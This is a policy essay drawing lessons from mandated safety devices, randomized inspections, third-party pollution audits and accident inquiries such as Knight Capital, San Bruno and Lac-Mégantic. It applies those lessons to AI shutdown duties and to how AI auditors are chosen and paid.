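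The likely reason is that most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles, so a strict limit on hours cuts the income of anyone who used to exceed it. A driver who once drove 12 hours at 55 miles an hour, but recorded only 11 hours, covered 660 miles. To cover the same distance within the limit, he now has to average 60 miles an hour. Balthrop told Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, that a driver whose dashboard shows 20 minutes left has every incentive to "rush a little bit more". Tiredness may also cause fewer fatal truck crashes than the department assumed. The University of Arkansas notes that earlier research found only a limited link between fatal crashes and tiredness, and a much stronger one between fatal crashes and unsafe driving.

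Enforcement of the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate mattered as well as the device itself. Officials enforced the mandate lightly until April 2018 and then raised the penalties. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports the researchers' raw figures for drivers who own their trucks. Inspectors found deliberate violations of the hours rules in 10.6 percent of inspections before the mandate, 8.0 percent under light enforcement and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement, so more than 40 percent of the improvement came after the penalties rose. The rate then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to how seldom inspectors stop any one driver.

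An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes the finding on unsafe driving, though not the one on crashes. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after, and found that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. He credits the tracking systems that companies often buy along with the logging device, because these systems show managers how fast each truck is going. But his figures combine large and small companies, and the mandate was already in force for more than three months of his "before" period.

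The crash result is still less certain than the result on hours. Crashes depend on weather, traffic and other drivers, and the data end less than nine months after the mandate began. The eight large companies also differ from single-truck operators in many ways besides their logging devices. The study gives good reason to doubt that the mandate quickly made roads safer, but weaker reason to think it made them more dangerous.

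Some of the devices were also fraudulent. Makers certify their own devices as meeting the federal standard. In November 2026 the regulator removed 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that some providers allegedly let trucking companies phone a support line to erase driving time, and that others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. The regulator had already announced a tougher approval process. It said self-certification had allowed noncompliant devices onto the list and revoked ones to return (Transport Topics, *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*).

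*ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a study in which trucking companies that inspectors caught tampering with electronic logging devices in May 2026 had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than others. A company that falsifies its logs probably neglects safety in other ways too, so the tampering may have caused few of those crashes. A disabled device is still a useful sign to inspectors of where to look next.

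### Phone kill switches

A 2014 California law required smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015 and sold in the state to have a kill switch, so that owners could remotely disable a stolen phone and prevent the thief from using it. Morgan Lewis' *California's New Kill Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves* (2014) points out that owners could also turn the feature off.

Manufacturers complied easily with California's kill-switch rule. According to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015), they indicated that most phones sold in the United States would meet the Californian standard, because they did not want to make a separate phone for one state. A few companies make most phones, so one state's rule could reach the whole country.

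Phone theft fell sharply, but the best-known figures come from before California's law took effect. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, and a similar feature for Android phones followed in early 2014. *Smartphone Kill Switch Law Effective in California July 1*, in Government Technology, reports that by early 2015 phone thefts had fallen 16 percent in New York, 22 percent in San Francisco and 40 percent in London, where the law did not apply. Across the United States, Consumer Reports estimated that thefts dropped from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, as eWeek reported. The 2014 figure was still above Consumer Reports' estimate of 1.6 million for 2012, so the drop followed an unusually bad year.

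The voluntary locks therefore caused most of the early decline. But manufacturers did not add them entirely by choice, because prosecutors in San Francisco and New York had been pressing for the locks and lobbying for laws to make them compulsory. The threat of a mandate may have had much of the effect that a mandate would have had, and theft figures cannot show how far Apple was responding to that threat and how far it simply wanted to please its customers.

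The comparison between brands is better evidence that the lock worked. *Super Cali signs a kill-switch, campaigners say it's atrocious* (The Register, 2014) reports that iPhone thefts in San Francisco fell by 38 percent after Apple added it. The prosecutors' survey found that robberies of Samsung phones, which did not yet have an equivalent, rose by 12 percent over the same period. General changes in crime or policing would have affected both brands. But some thieves may have switched to Samsung phones, in which case total thefts fell by much less than 38 percent.

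California's main addition was to make people more likely to use the lock. Minnesota had passed a kill-switch law a few months earlier, but it did not require the lock to be active by default, as KCET's *Kill Switch Law Could Take Life Out of Smartphone Theft* explains. Fortune's *Smartphone thieves meet California's kill switch* (2014) described California's version as "automatically turned on". The bill's wording was slightly weaker, since it required the phone to prompt its owner to enable the lock during set-up. It also required the lock to survive a factory reset.

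The default matters because a thief cannot tell from the outside whether a phone is locked. Suppose a stolen phone sells for $200 unlocked and $20 for parts if locked. If 30 percent of owners use the lock, a thief gets an average of $146 per phone. If 90 percent use it, the average falls to $38, and even people who never turned on the lock become less attractive targets. Apple moved from an opt-in lock to an opt-out one in September 2014. Thefts were already falling while the lock was opt-in, so the theft figures do not isolate the effect of that change.

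Northfork could face the same problem with its AI agent. A developer might supply a stop function that stays inactive until each customer connects it to their own equipment. Many customers would then have no working stop function, even though the developer had supplied one.

### Trading limits and the Knight Capital loss

Stockbrokers' computers can send thousands of orders a second to an exchange, so a fault can lose a lot of money before anyone understands it. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to the markets. The rule requires controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit. Brokers must also write down their controls and procedures and regularly review whether they work, and the chief executive must certify that these comply with the rule.

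The rule therefore requires both safeguards and planning. The controls must be "reasonably designed", but each broker decides the details of what to build.

On August 1, 2012, eight months after the rule took full effect, Knight Capital lost control of its order router. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software in late July on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required anyone to. The eighth server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated that code, so when customers' orders arrived with the setting switched on, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders.

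Knight received 212 such orders from customers. Its router made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing them, leaving the firm with about $6.65 billion of unwanted stock positions. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several apparent safeguards. The account that held the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened, but the screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

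The firm also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic stop for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build one. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes, even without knowing the cause, would have saved about $400 million.

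The planning duty did not make up for these gaps. According to the SEC (2013), Knight's review mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, rather than concentrating on what might happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 did not state that the controls complied with the rule. The case was the SEC's first under the rule, and it came after the loss. An outsider who had asked Knight a year earlier to demonstrate how it would stop its router might have found the problem with little effort.

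Knight agreed to pay a penalty of $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost it. The case complicates the incentive condition, which compares what a safeguard costs a firm with what the firm gains or avoids in penalties, because Knight stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money and still did not connect its limits. A larger fine might have helped, but Knight seems to have overlooked the danger more than it underestimated the potential cost.

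Knight's failure cannot show how often the rule works, because trades that a limit blocks rarely make the news. One British case includes both blocked and completed trades. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Regulators later found that automatic controls that did not depend on his judgement had blocked $255 billion of it. He could dismiss the warnings on the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order.

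European trading rules are closer to a shutdown duty. Since 2018 they have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders. Such a function could have helped Knight, though someone there would still have had to decide to use it.

### San Bruno and the thirty-minute valve

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst beneath San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people, destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The local fire department set up a command post within ten minutes, but PG&E took 95 minutes to cut off the gas.

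The pipeline had valves that could isolate the broken section, but employees had to travel to them and close them by hand. The NTSB concluded that the lack of automatic or remotely controlled valves and PG&E's poor emergency procedures made the accident more severe. The CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, drew on the same findings in its case against the company.

The San Bruno fire kept burning because firefighters could not put it out until the gas stopped. PG&E officials testified that a remote valve could have cut off the gas in 20 minutes. Before the fire, a PG&E engineer had written in a memo, based on industry research, that most of the damage from a ruptured gas line occurs in the first 30 seconds, LAist reported from the NTSB's hearing. If so, a faster valve would prevent little of the damage.

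No valve could have prevented the first explosion, and nobody can say how many of the eight people who died would have survived if the gas had been shut off sooner. About 47.6 million cubic feet of gas escaped. If it had escaped at a constant rate, closing the line after 20 minutes would have kept almost four-fifths of it in the pipe. The actual share would have been smaller because gas escapes fastest at the start, but firefighters would still have had more than an hour longer to save houses.

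A remote valve would also not have fixed PG&E's organisational problems. According to the NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report*, during a 1981 leak in San Francisco the company sent people who were neither trained nor equipped to close valves, and it was slow to shut the line down. In both accidents, PG&E had the means to stop the gas but could not get qualified people to the valves in time.

Until 2022, federal rules left operators to decide, as part of their own risk plans, whether an automatic or remote valve was worthwhile. That year the federal pipeline regulator began requiring valves that can isolate a rupture on large new gas transmission lines, and on old ones when an operator replaces a long enough stretch. The operator must close the valves as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 minutes after identifying a rupture.

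This prescriptive rule also sets a performance figure. The operator must have a valve, which can be automatic, remote or, if the operator shows the regulator that the result is equally safe, something else. If it relies on a valve that people close by hand, it must prove in a yearly drill that they can do so in time, and change its arrangements if it fails. The drill tests the staff as well as the equipment, as Northfork's engineer did when she found that a four-second cut-off needed an eleven-minute handover.

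The 30 minutes begin only when the operator identifies the rupture. A company that took an hour to identify one could meet the limit and still let gas burn for an hour and a half, almost as long as at San Bruno. The regulator tried to shorten this delay by listing warning signs, such as a sudden drop in pressure, that operators must investigate promptly. A deadline for stopping an AI system would need similar warning signs, because operators can watch a failure without recognising it, as Knight's staff did when their positions grew.

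It is too early to say whether the valve rule has reduced harm. It applies only to lines built since April 2023, most of the country's pipelines are older, and large ruptures are rare. The pipe at San Bruno dated from 1956, so the rule would not have applied to it until PG&E replaced it. A duty that covers only new equipment would leave fewer gaps in AI, because companies replace their models every few months. However, a utility may keep the software around a model for much longer.

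### Why workers bypass machine guards

Guards and stop buttons have been compulsory in factories for longer than in any of these industries. The guards are usually installed, but workers often bypass them. In a 2006 report by Germany's federation of workplace accident insurers, safety specialists estimated that about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed some or all of the time, and they linked about a quarter of accidents on such machines to bypassing. These figures are estimates by people who visit factories, not a count of machines, but even half that rate of bypassing would be a serious problem.

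Workers mostly defeat guards to get their work done. Guards can slow production, block the view of the work or stop the machine whenever someone clears a jam. If a guard adds 20 seconds to each of 90 jams in a shift, the worker loses half an hour. A worker whose pay or standing depends on output feels that loss every day but may never suffer the injury that the guard prevents. Supervisors under the same pressure may say nothing. Better design is part of the remedy, since a worker has little reason to defeat a guard that lets him clear a jam safely and quickly. Under the international standard for devices that stop a machine when its guard is open, designers are expected to look for such motives in advance.

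An emergency stop button differs in this respect because it doesn't interfere with the worker's job until he presses it. He has less reason to disable it, but it also protects him less, since someone has to see the danger and reach the button in time. European machinery law therefore allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

Northfork's manual cut-off resembles the stop button. An automatic cut-off would start to resemble the guard if it tripped twice a week on harmless behaviour and each trip meant eleven minutes of manual switching. Before long, someone in the control room would probably raise its threshold or turn it off. A regulator that wanted the automatic cut-off to stay in use would have to check how often it tripped needlessly, as well as whether it worked on the day of the inspection.

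### From having the device to being safer

Rules that named a device usually got it installed. When a rule described only what the controls should achieve, as the SEC's did, at least one large firm left out a crucial control.

| Case | What the rule required | Did firms comply? | What happened to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck logs | An electronic device that records driving time | Mostly; hours violations fell, but some devices were fraudulent | Crashes at small companies did not fall; unsafe driving violations rose |
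| Phone locks | A remote lock, with a prompt to turn it on | Yes, largely before the deadline | Thefts fell, mostly before the law took effect |
| Trading controls | Automatic limits, written procedures and a chief executive's certificate | Knight did not; no general count | Knight lost over $460 million; blocked errors go mostly unseen |
| Gas valves | On new lines, valves that close within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
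| Machine guards | Guards and emergency stops | Usually installed, often bypassed | Bypassed devices linked to about a quarter of accidents on metalworking machines |

The prediction about devices still holds, but it needs a correction. It allowed that a device might do little to prevent other accidents. The truck study raises the possibility that a device can make other dangers worse, if it costs people money and they can recover that money by taking a risk the device does not measure.

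An off switch alone is unlikely to have that effect, since it does not slow an AI agent down in normal use, but a rule requiring a person to approve each of the agent's actions might. If Northfork's operators had to approve 200 switching actions an hour, they would have 18 seconds for each and would soon approve them without looking. The log would still show full compliance, just as an electronic log can show a legal day's driving by someone who was speeding for most of the day.

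The number of firms also affects how well a device rule works. AI developers are more like phone manufacturers, which are few enough for an official to test every one. The companies that use their models are more like truck owners, who are too numerous to inspect often and under more pressure to keep working. A shutdown duty on developers should therefore be easy to enforce. Montana dropped a duty for infrastructure operators to be able to return to human control, and that duty would be harder to enforce. However, failures at San Bruno and Knight occurred among the people running the system.

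The AI Kill Switch Act leaves most of this to the Department of Homeland Security. Like the phone law, it lists what a company must be able to do, but it sets no time limit and requires no drill before an emergency. The department could adopt a time limit and drills from the pipeline rule. California's recommendation that developers demonstrate a shutdown is closer to the pipeline rule. It would be closer still if an outsider chose when to hold the test, the response was timed from the first warning sign, and the test ended only when customers were running safely without the AI model.

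## Experiments on inspection and auditing

An outside check on a safety plan or a shutdown switch helps only if the outsider reports honestly and the firm has a reason to respond. The effect of ordinary inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a firm just after an accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway.

Some researchers have avoided this problem by studying safety and pollution checks assigned to firms by lottery. Their results help explain when a check changes what firms do.

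### Random inspections of workplaces

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 others that the agency had not chosen. They matched each inspected firm with the one closest in number of employees in the same industry and region. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

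Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could plausibly be as small as 2 percent. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries.

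The inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment and payroll grew at about the same rate in both groups. There was no detectable fall in sales, but the data could not rule out a drop of 8 percent.

The US Department of Labor classed this study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence as moderate, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the inspection lottery and had to build their own comparison group. According to the department's review, inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that the lottery had chosen, and some of the skipped firms may have ended up in that group.

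Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarizes a later study by the same three researchers, of a federal programme that selected workplaces by a proper lottery. The study covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Over the year of selection and the next three, the selected workplaces had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces, and the estimated reduction at those was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost roughly $4,250.

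The federal result narrowly missed statistical significance. It may also be slightly too low, because inspectors visited 24 percent of the unselected workplaces within the following three years. But it comes from a much larger sample and a cleaner design than the California result, so the benefit of a typical inspection is probably closer to 4 percent than to 9.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

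In many audits, unlike these inspections, the firm hires the person who checks it. The Indian state of Gujarat has used such a system for polluting factories since 1996. Each factory pays a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year and send a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happened when the factory no longer chose or paid its auditor.

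The existing rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, could strike off an auditor for false reports, and limited each team to 15 factories a year. An audit firm could not audit the same factory more than three years running. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

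The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. A lottery put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor. It could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. The fee covered the work and left a small profit, and it did not depend on pleasing the factory.
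- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Their colleges were not allowed to audit these factories themselves.
- **Bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

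The researchers also ordered back-checks at factories still under the old system, to measure how honest its auditors were. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, and that nearly three-quarters were just below it. The back-checks found that 59 percent were above the limit.

The new system made false reports much rarer. Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as legal was 29 percentage points higher in audits than in back-checks under the old system, and about 5 points higher under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

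Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their overall pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, and their water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre. The average was 191 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30. The researchers found no clear change in air pollution.

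A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real, but the exact size of the reduction in pollution is uncertain.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These factories were the most likely to face a serious penalty after an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

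The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The bonus may have mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began and did not jump under the old system. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could easily take a higher fee without doing better audits, and back-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients.

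### More visits, little change

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They worked with the regulator to double the rate at which government inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of factories. The extra visits were also allocated at random within that group. Compliance rose only slightly.

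The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the factories less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The extra visits were random, so they found fewer of the extreme violators, which were the ones the regulator punished severely. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experiment's main result.

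By contrast, the reformed audits gave the regulator better information about the factories that submitted reports. About 70 percent of factories under the new system did so each year. The regulator needed this information because, although it made good use of what it knew, its own knowledge of which factories were polluting was poor. Extra visits to factories with modest violations produced little information that it would act on.

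Random inspections seem to have worked better in the American studies, perhaps because officials limited the lotteries to high-risk workplaces. California's lottery covered dangerous industries, and the federal one covered workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Weaker, non-random evidence suggests that pollution inspections also work in the United States. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants cut their air emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection, and that industries with cheap remedies responded more strongly.

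### One fine and its neighbours

Comparing firms that officials visit with firms they don't misses any effect on firms that only hear about enforcement. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, looked for that effect among 217 large American pulp and paper mills, using data from 1988 to 1996. Regulators inspected each mill about once a year. They issued 44 formal warnings and orders without a fine, but only 24 fines for the water pollution studied, averaging $48,000 each.

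In the year after a mill was fined, violations fell by about two-thirds across the state, and other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. In the second year, violations were still nearly 30 percent lower than they would have been without the fine. Formal warnings had no detectable effect, even on the mill that received one. An additional inspection reduced violations somewhat for a year, but by much less than an additional fine did.

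A $48,000 fine is small for a large paper mill, so the money alone can hardly explain the response. Mills probably took the fine as a sign that the regulator was willing to punish. The incentive condition weighs the cost of a safeguard against its private benefit and the expected penalty, and the fine raised the *chance* of a penalty for every mill in the state.

All the mills already faced regular inspections, and the study could measure only the effect of adding one more, so these results don't show that inspections are unnecessary. There were also only 24 fines, and they were not imposed at random. A state that had just become stricter might have fined one mill and also deterred the others in ways the data don't record. The mills reported their own pollution, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that the reports changed when an inspector was present.

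News of a fine should travel even faster among AI developers than among paper mills, because AI developers are few and closely watched. But a fine can only make developers think a penalty is more likely. It can't raise the maximum penalty, which is only $1 million under SB 53. Violations would also be harder to prove, because AI companies' safety frameworks often lack numerical limits like those in a paper mill's permit.

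### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord will start with roughly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Under California's November 2026 recommendations, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Gujarat's experience suggests that assigning auditors matters more than licensing them, since auditors there already needed a certificate that they could lose for lying.

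The way auditors are paid needs to change too. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the California panel also wants to fund a public computing programme with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Companies would apparently still pay their auditors directly, and the surcharge would give them another reason to prefer a cheap audit. It would be better for developers to pay a levy to the state, which would pay each auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover a thorough audit.

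Random assignment is harder for frontier AI because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, whereas 42 audit firms were working on the factories in the experiment's first year. Even if the state arranges the next job, an auditor that offends a developer may soon need its cooperation again. An auditor may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work. With a single term of perhaps three years, which neither side could renew or end early, the auditor would have time to learn the systems and would not need to win the next contract.

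Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to lose, which may be one advantage of a small market, but they add that this has not kept reporting reliable in the United States. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings despite the "soft pressure" one of its staff described, but a regulator should not have to depend on every auditor doing the same.

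The back-checks are the most difficult part to copy, because AI risk has no equivalent of an emissions meter. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe and see who was right. For an AI developer, that would work for some claims and not for others:

| Claim in an audit report | Could a second team check it? |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests its framework promises | Yes, by reading the logs and repeating a sample of tests |
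| The developer can withdraw the model within an hour | Yes, by timing an unannounced drill |
| Only named staff can copy the model's weights | Mostly, by examining permissions and attempting a copy |
| The model cannot help someone build a weapon | Partly, because tests cover only some of the ways it might help |
| The remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable | No, because two competent auditors could honestly disagree |

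A bonus for accuracy makes sense for the claims at the top of the table, but for those at the bottom it could do harm by paying auditors to guess what the second team will conclude. The sampling would also have to change, because repeating 20 percent of six audits a year means repeating about one, which would reveal little about most auditors. A regulator could instead repeat a random 20 percent of the tests within every audit. The second team should come from a university or public institute that does no auditing for developers, like the engineering colleges used in Gujarat.

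AI auditors also depend more on the company they check than pollution auditors do. A pollution auditor can take a sample from a pipe, but an AI auditor needs the developer to provide the model, the logs and staff who can explain them. A developer could delay or limit access for an auditor it dislikes. A law that assigned auditors would therefore have to give them a right to the access they need and penalize developers that withheld it.

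There are so few frontier developers that a regulator can examine all of them every year. But there may be thousands of companies that use AI, such as Northfork, so the regulator has to choose which of these to visit. Random visits would mostly find minor faults. Inspectors could instead use incident reports and staff complaints to decide where to go more often, and make a few random visits to catch companies that never report anything.

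Gujarat's system would suit these companies better than it suits developers, because there are enough companies for random assignment to work and much of what matters can be measured. One auditor could time how long Northfork's operators take to regain control of a substation, and another could repeat the test unannounced two weeks later.

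## Audits, accident inquiries and interviews: how plans fail inside firms

A safety plan makes no difference until someone studies the real operation, notices a hazard, pays for a remedy and gets staff to use it. A firm can fail at any of these steps and still have a complete plan to show an inspector. Statistical studies seldom reveal which step failed. Accident inquiries, audits of regulators and interviews can reveal this, but not how common such failures are.

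### Copied plans

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 men. The damaged well leaked oil for almost three months. BP, which was in charge of the well, had a 582-page plan for oil spills in the region and a 52-page plan for that site.

An Associated Press analysis, which appeared in The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, found that the regional plan included walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the sensitive local wildlife. None of them lives near the Gulf. The plan dated from 2009, but one of the wildlife experts it named had died in 2005, and the phone numbers for several others were wrong. More seriously, the plan contained nothing on how to deal with a deep-water blowout, an uncontrolled release from a well on the seabed, according to a watchdog group's press release,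 PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?*

Other oil companies had plans like BP's. Mufson and Eilperin (2010) reported in the Washington Post that five companies had submitted plans of more than 500 pages with the same reassuring language, and that four of the plans mentioned walruses. The Center for Progressive Reform recalls a congressman telling the companies' executives that the only technology they seemed to rely on was "the Xerox machine". Each company had assured the government that it could handle a spill much larger than the one then under way, and the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved all five plans.

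Copying is the easiest way to meet a duty to write something. It can also be sensible, since companies that face the same hazard may benefit from sharing a tested procedure. But anyone who had compared the text with the Gulf would have removed the walruses, which suggests that nobody did. These were plans for cleaning up a spill, however, so the mistakes in them did not cause the explosion, and nobody has shown that a better plan would have made the spill much smaller.

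A plan's length is even weaker evidence of effort now that an AI model can write 500 pages in minutes. An inspector at Northfork would learn more by calling the phone numbers in its plan, or by asking a control-room operator to find the page on faulty sensors.

In October 2010 the US government responded to the disaster with a broader planning rule. The rule required offshore operators to adopt a safety management programme that the oil industry had previously only recommended to its members. Operators had to analyse their hazards, write operating procedures, manage changes and audit their own programmes. A revision in 2013 added independent auditors and gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work. But in 2010 the government also tightened its prescriptive rules on well design and on blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency, so later accident figures cannot show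 what the planning rule achieved on its own.

### A manual that nobody had seen

Canada has required its railways to have safety management systems since 2001. Each railway must set safety targets, assess its risks and check its own performance. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes how one small company, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), handled these duties.

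On the evening of July 5, 2013, an MMA engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes, but he tested them while the locomotives' air brakes were still on, so he could not tell that the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train. He left the lead locomotive running, which kept the air brakes pressurized. The locomotive was smoking heavily, and droplets of oil from it landed on the windshield of the taxi that came to collect him.

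The locomotive caught fire shortly before midnight. Firefighters shut it down with its emergency fuel cut-off, in line with the railway's instructions, and the fire went out. Nobody started another locomotive, and the air slowly leaked from the brakes. At about one in the morning the train rolled away. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the town centre, where the oil exploded and killed 47 people.

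The emergency switch worked, but the engine it stopped was also helping to hold the train. The same thing could happen at Northfork if the AI agent had taken over a task nobody had listed, such as restarting a sensor that often fails. Cutting off the agent would then stop that task too. A test of the switch alone would miss this unless the test lasted long enough for the sensor to fail.

MMA had a plan on file throughout. Transport Canada, the federal regulator, had reviewed the company's safety management system in 2003 and found it incomplete. MMA submitted a revised version that September, but the regulator did not audit it until March 2010. The auditors then interviewed 14 employees and managers, none of whom had ever seen the manual. Nobody had translated it into French. MMA said it had been waiting for Transport Canada to approve the 2003 version before putting it into practice, but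 Transport Canada does not approve these systems.

MMA promised to put its safety system fully into practice by October 2010 and to audit it by August 2011. Transport Canada did not check whether MMA had done so. The regulator's second audit, in 2012, covered only how MMA reported accidents. Officials ordered that audit after learning from the media that an MMA train had blocked a road crossing for a long time. MMA had still never audited its safety system when the runaway accident happened.

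### Hazards that the analysis left out

A company can also follow its risk assessment procedure but never apply it to the danger that matters. MMA's shipments of dangerous goods in Canada rose by 280 percent between 2011 and 2012, almost entirely because of crude oil. Managers discussed how the heavier trains would pull and brake, but they did not formally assess the risk. They also made no formal assessment when they began leaving trains unattended on the slope, because rules on securing a parked train already existed. When MMA cut its crews to one person, it assessed the change only because Transport Canada asked, and it did not consider how one person would secure a train that two had secured before.

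The prescriptive rule on brakes thus became a reason not to plan, as a required AI shutdown switch might.

American gas pipelines provide a larger sample. Since 2004 the federal pipeline regulator has required operators to run an "integrity management" programme for sections of large gas lines near homes, schools and other places where people gather. The operator must work out what could make the pipe fail, rank the risks, examine the pipe, repair any defects and repeat the process. The NTSB's *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015) is based on interviews with operators and inspectors and 20 years of accident data.

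They found that some operators had looked for the wrong danger. Direct assessment, which examines a pipe by digging up selected spots, finds only corrosion. In three serious failures between 2010 and 2012, including the one at San Bruno, the operator had used only this method and the pipe failed because of something other than corrosion. At San Bruno, PG&E's records were wrong, so its analysis did not flag the bad weld that eventually burst. PG&E had examined the pipeline as its plan directed, but that examination could not have found the flaw.

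The accident data are mixed. Serious accidents across all large gas lines averaged 0.13 a year per 1,000 miles in the decade before the rule and 0.19 in the decade after. The rate had been rising before 2004 and then levelled off, so the rule may have helped stop the rise. But the rule covered only about 7 percent of the mileage, which limits how much it could have changed the national rate. Changes in the price of gas also affected which accidents counted as serious.

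Comparing accidents by cause is more informative. The table gives the number of accidents of any severity from 2010 to 2013 and the rate per 1,000 miles over those four years, calculated from the NTSB's figures.

| Cause | Sections under the planning rule | Other sections |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, or failure of the pipe material or a weld | 5 accidents (0.25) | 95 accidents (0.34) |
| Everything else, such as faulty equipment or digging | 37 accidents (1.85) | 238 accidents (0.85) |

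Corrosion and material failures were about a quarter less common where the rule applied, but that difference rests on only five accidents and could be due to chance. Other accidents were more than twice as common there, partly because populated areas have more digging and more property to damage. The NTSB still concluded that the rule had kept corrosion and material failures rare, although it found no evidence that accidents as a whole had declined in the populated areas.

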